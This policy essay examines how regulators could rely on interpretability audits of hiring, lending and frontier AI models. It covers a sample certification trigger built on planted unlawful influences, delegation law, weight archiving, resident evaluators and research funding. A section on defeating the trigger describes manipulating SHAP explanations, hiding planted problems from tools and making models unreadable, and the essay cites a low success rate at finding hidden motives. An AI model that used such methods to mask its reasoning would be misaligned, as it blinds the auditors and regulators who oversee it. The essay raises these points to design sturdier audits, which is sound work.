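Experts in the field where the model is used have to define what it must or must not do. For hiring software, employment lawyers might say that it must not mark applicants down for a career break. Technical auditors then have to find the parts of the network that produce such a penalty and validate the finding, for instance by switching those parts off and checking that the penalty disappears. They also have to explain the finding in terms the lawyers understand and estimate how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers.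 If someone corrects the model, the auditors have to verify that the correction lasts and doesn't cause other problems.

Current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They can't automatically find the relevant parts of large models, or faithfully translate what they find into the experts' concepts with a measured estimate of coverage. Without that estimate, auditors might explain 60% of the penalty for career breaks and not know about the other 40%. The company may then fix part of the problem and announce that it has solved it.

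Mahale also proposes that evidence should be fit to file with a regulator only if competent analysts would mostly reach the same conclusion. The test is to repeat the analysis with every defensible combination of settings, such as how parts of the network are switched off and how the result is scored, and count how often the most common conclusion appears. A regulator who tolerates 10% disagreement would require that conclusion in at least 90% of the repeats.

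In Mahale's experiment, the most common explanation appeared 41% of the time and attributed the model's behaviour to the early layers. The second most common, at 28%, attributed the same behaviour to the late layers. Even for the simplest statement to someone affected by a decision, which had only two possible answers, the most common answer appeared just 73% of the time. Requiring everyone to use the same value for the most influential setting wouldn't solve this, because pairs of analysts who shared that value still disagreed 59% of the time. The results might differ for other tools or larger models.

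### A sample trigger

The following example of a trigger has invented numbers. It concerns language models that score job applicants, and it uses planted problems because otherwise no one would know how many a tool should find.

| Element | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Duty | Sellers must examine each hiring model with a certified tool before sale, and correct any unlawful influence on its scores. |
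| Test | The certifier prepares 400 models of current designs. It plants an unlawful influence in 200 and leaves 200 clean. Auditors do not know which are which. |
| What counts as a find | Auditors locate the cause, show that switching it off removes the effect, describe it well enough for an employment lawyer to predict scores for new CVs, and make a correction that lasts. |
| Pass mark | Auditors find at least 180 of the 200, and at least 40 more than auditors without the tool. At least 90% of repeated analyses agree. |
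| False-alarm limit | Auditors wrongly accuse at most 4 of the 200 clean models. |
| Certifier | A public laboratory runs the test twice, with new models each time, and publishes the results. The tool must pass both times. |
| Notice | The duty starts 18 months after certification. |
| Lapse | The certifier repeats the test every year on new designs. If auditors find fewer than 160 planted problems or wrongly accuse more than 10 clean models, the duty stops for that design. A person must then review every rejection until a tool passes. |

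Current tools would almost certainly fail, given the 15% success rate in the hidden-motive trial. The comparison with auditors who don't have the tool checks whether a cheaper method works just as well. If auditors could find 170 of the planted problems by changing one fact in a CV and running the system again, legislators should require that test instead of inspections of companies' networks.

The false-alarm limit has to be strict because most models may have no unlawful influence. Suppose 1,000 hiring models are on sale and 50 have one. A tool that finds 90% of problems and wrongly flags 2% of clean models would flag 45 models correctly and 19 wrongly. If it wrongly flagged 10% of clean models, it would flag 95 wrongly, and about two-thirds of its findings would be false. Companies would soon ignore the tool or fight every finding in court.

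Running the test twice makes a bad tool less likely to pass by luck. A tool that wrongly flags 5% of clean models on average has about a 2.6% chance of flagging no more than 4 of 200, which is low enough to pass. If 20 such tools were tested, there would be a 41% chance that at least one passed. Requiring each tool to pass twice cuts that chance to about 1.4%. This matters even more for tests of powerful models, where accepting a bad tool could do much more harm than rejecting a good one.

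### How companies could defeat it

A toolmaker could study the published results and build a tool that is good at finding the kinds of problems the certifier tends to plant. The real problems in hiring models may be different, because nobody planted them. The certifier can invent new problems each year and include some found in real products, but it can't include problems that nobody has thought of. A high score would therefore be better evidence about known types of discrimination than about unknown ones.

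Sellers could also hide problems from the tool. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, cite research showing that people can manipulate SHAP so that it credits harmless facts while the model relies on sensitive ones. They favour certification based on interpretability, but warn that "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny, could create false confidence in audits. In the sample trigger, the certifier could ask a separate team to try its hardest to hide a quarter of the planted problems from the tool.

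The lapse rule could tempt a company that dislikes the duty to switch to a design that the tool can't read, because the duty would then stop for that design. The sample trigger therefore requires a person to review every rejection while the duty is lapsed. If 100,000 people apply through the software each year, 90% are rejected and each review takes five minutes, the company has to pay for 7,500 hours of review a year. Many companies would rather choose a readable design. A cheaper fallback would ease the burden on companies whose models had become unreadable by accident, but it would also reward those that had made theirs unreadable on purpose.

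Both toolmakers and sellers would have reasons to influence the certifier. A toolmaker whose product passes gains thousands of customers who must buy a tool of that kind, while sellers save money if no tool ever passes. The people who know enough to run the test will often have worked for one side or hope to. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for guidelines that researchers develop through continuous collaborative review. This would make it harder for one company to dictate the method, although researchers employed by toolmakers would probably do much of the reviewing.

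How auditors are paid seems to make a large difference to how accurately they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors check a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. A legislature could set up the trigger's test in the same way, funded by a tax on all sellers and toolmakers. But judging an explanation is harder than measuring smoke, so checking the auditors would require more expertise.

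### Who has the power to start a duty

A court might object that the legislature had handed its job to a laboratory. EU legislators can delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law to the Commission, and they have to define the power's objectives, content, scope and duration. A duty to examine the inside of every hiring model is arguably essential. The safest course would be for the Parliament and the Council to write the duty, the pass mark and the false-alarm limit into the law. The laboratory would then only measure how well a tool performed, and the Commission would announce when a tool had met both thresholds. Letting the laboratory choose its own pass mark would be riskier, because the Court of Justice has long objected to giving outside bodies wide discretion.

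American courts have accepted triggers for more than a century. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president suspend duty-free imports of goods such as sugar and coffee from countries whose own tariffs he considered unfair. Congress had decided what would happen, and the president only had to determine whether the conditions existed. A trigger based on a count of 180 out of 200 leaves less room for judgement than that one. But using a private certifier would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than using a public laboratory, because American courts are suspicious of laws that let private companies regulate their competitors.

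Fixing the numbers in the law makes the trigger easier to defend in court but harder to correct. If a pass mark of 180 turns out to be far too easy, only legislators can raise it, and they may take as long as Congress has taken to act on email. As a compromise, the law could let the Commission raise or lower the pass mark within a range, say 170 to 195, unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

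The Parliament's complaint about predictability applies to this trigger too. A seller designing a product in 2028 wouldn't know whether the duty would start in 2031, in 2040 or never. But the yearly results would give sellers some warning. If the best tool found 90 planted problems one year, 130 the next and 165 the year after, they could start preparing before the 18 months' notice began.

Fixed dates are also less predictable than they seem, because legislators may move them if the methods or standards aren't ready. Companies that had spent money to be ready for the high-risk duties by 2 August 2026 learned less than a week beforehand that the new law had taken effect and they had another 16 months. Under the sample trigger, the duty at least wouldn't start before a tool existed.

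The law would still adapt slowly. If a good tool appeared in January 2030, passed both tests by January 2031 and became compulsory 18 months later, the duty would start in July 2032, two and a half years after the tool appeared. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, an adjusting law with that delay would have an average loss of 2.25 at even odds, against 2.5 for a law that never changed. Cutting the notice period from 18 months to six would reduce the average loss to 1.75, but small sellers might not have time to adapt their products.

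## Which measures are useful whichever way the science goes?

A trigger doesn't help people a model rejects before the duty starts. Under the sample trigger, someone rejected in 2028 could not have the hiring model inspected, and by July 2032 the seller might well have deleted it. Even without knowing when or whether a good tool will arrive, legislators can prevent some of this loss, most simply by requiring companies to keep their old models.

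### Scraps in a case file

In 1982, a Virginia jury convicted Marvin Anderson, aged 18, of a rape he hadn't committed. Mary Jane Burton, a scientist at the state laboratory, had tested the evidence for blood types, which was about all anyone could do with it before DNA testing existed. She also taped leftover bits of swab and thread into her case files. The authorities later destroyed the main evidence, but in 2001 the laboratory found Burton's scraps, and a DNA test cleared Anderson after he had spent 15 years in prison. Scraps from Burton's files cleared about a dozen people in all.

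A company could likewise keep a model that nobody can interpret yet. In some ways models make better evidence than bloodstains, which decay and get used up in testing. A company can copy a model's weights perfectly and rerun the same decision as often as it likes.

To rerun a decision, an investigator needs the weights of the exact version, the model's full input (including any standing instructions), the software and its settings, and any random numbers it used. Suppose a lender uses a language model with a trillion weights to assess 100,000 applications a year, each about 1,000 tokens long. The model has 60 layers, with 7,000 activations per layer for each token. The table gives rough sizes for the records and how long the AI Act requires companies to keep them.

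| Record | Approximate size | Required period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Small | 10 years after the system goes on sale |
| Automatic logs | Depends on the system | At least six months |
| Full text of a year's applications | 0.5 gigabytes | None, except for any text in the logs |
| Weights of one version | 2,000 gigabytes | Not listed in Article 18 or 19 |
| Activations for a year's applications | 84,000 gigabytes | Not listed, but a rerun would recreate them |

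At $20 a month per 1,000 gigabytes, storing one version's weights would cost $480 a year. A developer that released a new version every month and kept each for ten years would eventually store 120 versions, at $57,600 a year. Every lender that rented the model could rely on the same copies. An ordinary credit-scoring network with a million weights takes up about as much space as a photograph. Keeping old software working would probably cost more than the storage. Chips also differ slightly in how they round numbers, so a rerun on newer machines might occasionally give a different answer.

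### Six months or ten years

The ten-year rule is in Article 18. Sellers of high-risk systems must keep technical and quality-management documents, papers from outside inspectors and a declaration that the system complies. The list, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, doesn't mention weights. Article 19 requires sellers to keep logs for at least six months unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The same minimum applies to organisations that use the systems, according to *Record keeping*.

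Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. Even if these duties had already applied to the software that missed the patient's nodule, the manufacturer could have deleted the logs four months before she knew she was ill. Ten years can also be too short a time to keep documents, because the period starts when the system goes on sale. If hiring software went on sale in January 2028 and rejected someone in December 2037, the seller could throw away the documents a month later.

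In the United States, California and New York require frontier developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years. New York's original RAISE Act went further by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, according to National Law Review. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* doesn't list this duty in its summary of the amended law. Even the original duty covered tests of a model, not the model's decisions about individual people.

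None of these rules is designed to let people re-examine an old decision with a later tool. The Virginia cases suggest adding model weights to the list in Article 18 and keeping them for as long as someone could bring a claim. Under the Product Liability Directive, that period is generally ten years after the product goes on sale, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. At least one developer seems to consider the cost acceptable. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly to allow research on old models. Such a promise might not be kept if the developer went bankrupt.

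If a good interpretability tool became available in 2033, a regulator could use it on archived models to find out how many of 1,000 loan refusals from 2028 depended on the applicant's sex. The archive would help even without such a tool, because the rerun test that Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended works only on the model that made the decision. A lender that replaced its network in May can't use the new one to find out why it refused someone in April.

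The comparison with DNA is limited because DNA could show that Anderson was innocent, while a perfect reading of a lending model would show why it refused an applicant but not whether she would have repaid. She could learn the true reason and perhaps bring a discrimination claim, but often she still would not get the loan.

### Letters about illness and divorce

Companies may not want to store evidence against themselves. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company that deletes a model has less to disclose. A duty to keep models would remove that advantage, particularly if courts presumed a defect whenever a company breached that duty.

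Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because nobody outside the company needs to see the weights until there is a dispute. A court could then restrict who sees them, as the Court of Justice required for Dun & Bradstreet's formula.

Privacy is harder to protect. Loan applications can mention illnesses and divorces, and data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The chance that someone will invent a tool is a weak reason to keep everybody's applications for ten years. Instead, the lender could give each applicant a copy of her file, let her decide whether to keep it, and store only a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. If she brought the file back in 2033, the lender could recompute the code to check that it was genuine. A regulator looking for patterns would need more than the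 files people happened to keep, so the lender might also store an encrypted random sample of, say, 1,000 applications.

This doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the weights can contain personal information too. The Federation of American Scientists warns that attackers can extract text that a model memorised during training.

The main risk of archiving frontier models is theft, since every archived copy is another one to steal. A company could keep the archive offline and encrypted, and split the key with a regulator so that neither could open it alone. Opening it would be slow, but investigators might need it only every few years. An old model that could help someone make a biological weapon would still be dangerous long after better models replaced it. Legislators could therefore start with models that make decisions about people, which are usually less attractive to thieves, and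 write separate rules for frontier models.

### Access without taking the weights away

An archive is of little use if only its owner can examine it, and the same is true of current models. Outsiders can't use most interpretability methods without a model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of open models such as Qwen. If a company keeps its weights secret, researchers could send it their programs, run them on its machines and take away only the results.

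California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) removes one possible obstacle to outside evaluation. Under the law, giving a third party a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as "deploying" it, so it doesn't trigger the duty to publish a transparency report. But the law doesn't require developers to give third parties access.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to have independent evaluators assess their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions. A company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption could excuse the models that most need outside evaluation, because a model that performs much like another on tests may still work differently inside.

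The computing cost can be modest for smaller models. At $3 per chip per hour, the main stage of training Anthropic's autoencoders for Gemma-3-27B would cost about $1,700. The same work on a leading company's model would cost far more, and the company's engineers would have to spend time helping the visitors.

If interpretability succeeds, outsiders with access to a company's model can check what the company claims to have found in it. If it stalls, their disagreements can still alert regulators to unreliable results. Mahale's results depended heavily on the choice of settings, so a regulator who hears from only one team could relax a safeguard because of a result that a second team would have contradicted.

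### Evaluators who stay

Outsiders who only visit a company also arrive late and leave early, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did. Several American proposals would instead put evaluators inside companies before anything goes wrong.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally and before release. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations instead. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. California may do the same through a proposal called the Assure Act, which Washenko (2026) describes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

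Supporters mostly stress independence. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits because voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Representative Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

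Resident evaluators could make that easier. If the company's researchers invented a good tool, an evaluator could see it work and ask to use it without waiting for a standards committee. If they didn't, she could still watch the tests, read the model's written reasoning and check that the company was keeping its records. She might also notice if the company quietly dropped an experiment that was producing unwelcome results.

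Qualified auditors are scarce. California Assembly reports that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits, but only from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to report how much they involved outside evaluators. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would similarly start only after 18 months.

Evaluators may also grow too close to the companies they work in. US regulators have stationed examiners inside the largest banks for decades, and this did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008. Rotating the evaluators would help, and so would paying them from a central fund, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat were. New York already makes large developers share the cost of the office that administers the RAISE Act. Ten evaluators at each of five companies would cost $20 million a year at $400,000 each, which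 companies of this size could easily afford.

### What a company looked for

The public can't observe AI companies from the inside, so it depends on what they publish. Amodei proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, and thought this was worth doing in any case, with "few meaningful downsides".

Enacted laws don't require this. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with transparency laws for frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. The list doesn't mention interpretability. A developer that examined its model's activations during an assessment would probably report this, but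 one that didn't examine them wouldn't have to disclose that. New York requires much the same report, but Morrison Foerster notes that the state's new office can impose additional reporting requirements, so it could ask about interpretability without a new statute.

A developer could answer in a page or two, naming the tools it used, the version it examined and the number of transcripts it checked, then reporting what it found and what the tools were likely to miss. "We didn't use any" would be an acceptable answer. If interpretability succeeded, these reports would show which developers were falling behind and help a court decide whether a tool had become generally acknowledged. If interpretability stalled, readers would at least learn that a reassuring safety report was based on behaviour alone.

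This fits the purpose of SB 53 as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trust but Verify*. Acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks, so the law is meant to produce evidence for later decisions. But companies choose much of that evidence themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a warning from California's expert report that "transparency alone is insufficient", since tobacco companies misled the public despite the available evidence. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It also lets developers black out trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

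Disclosure could also backfire by attracting audits to explainable models, as Lambin and Raizonville describe. Resident evaluators at every large developer would mostly remove this problem, because no developer could escape scrutiny by keeping its models opaque.

### Paying for a tool that may never arrive

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have both shifted towards work with nearer-term uses, which strengthens the case for public funding of longer-term research. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that the US government make interpretability a strategic research priority and support it with grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, but it doesn't estimate the cost.

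Grants and advance market commitments differ in what the public loses if the research fails. A grant is spent whether or not the research succeeds. Under an advance market commitment, the government promises to buy a product that meets a stated standard. It might promise $200 million for the first tool to pass the sample trigger's test twice. If no tool passed, taxpayers would pay only for the testing. However, the promise of a later purchase wouldn't cover a university team's salaries for ten years, so a sensible programme would include some grants too.

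The memo also recommends research agreements between federal agencies, AI companies and interpretability researchers. Agencies that know about weapons and espionage would try to make a model misbehave, and the researchers would look inside it for the causes. Even if the researchers found no causes, the agencies' tests would give the company a list of weaknesses to fix by other means.

The memo's third proposal, a preference for interpretable systems in government purchasing, is riskier. An agency would add a penalty to bids for opaque systems when comparing offers. With a 10% penalty, a $10 million opaque system would lose to an interpretable one at $10.6 million. The memo acknowledges that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult. An agency can already tell that a scoring table is more interpretable than a neural network, so it could apply the preference to credit and benefit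 decisions now. But when choosing between two large language models, it might pay extra for the one with the more convincing explanations, whether or not they were true.
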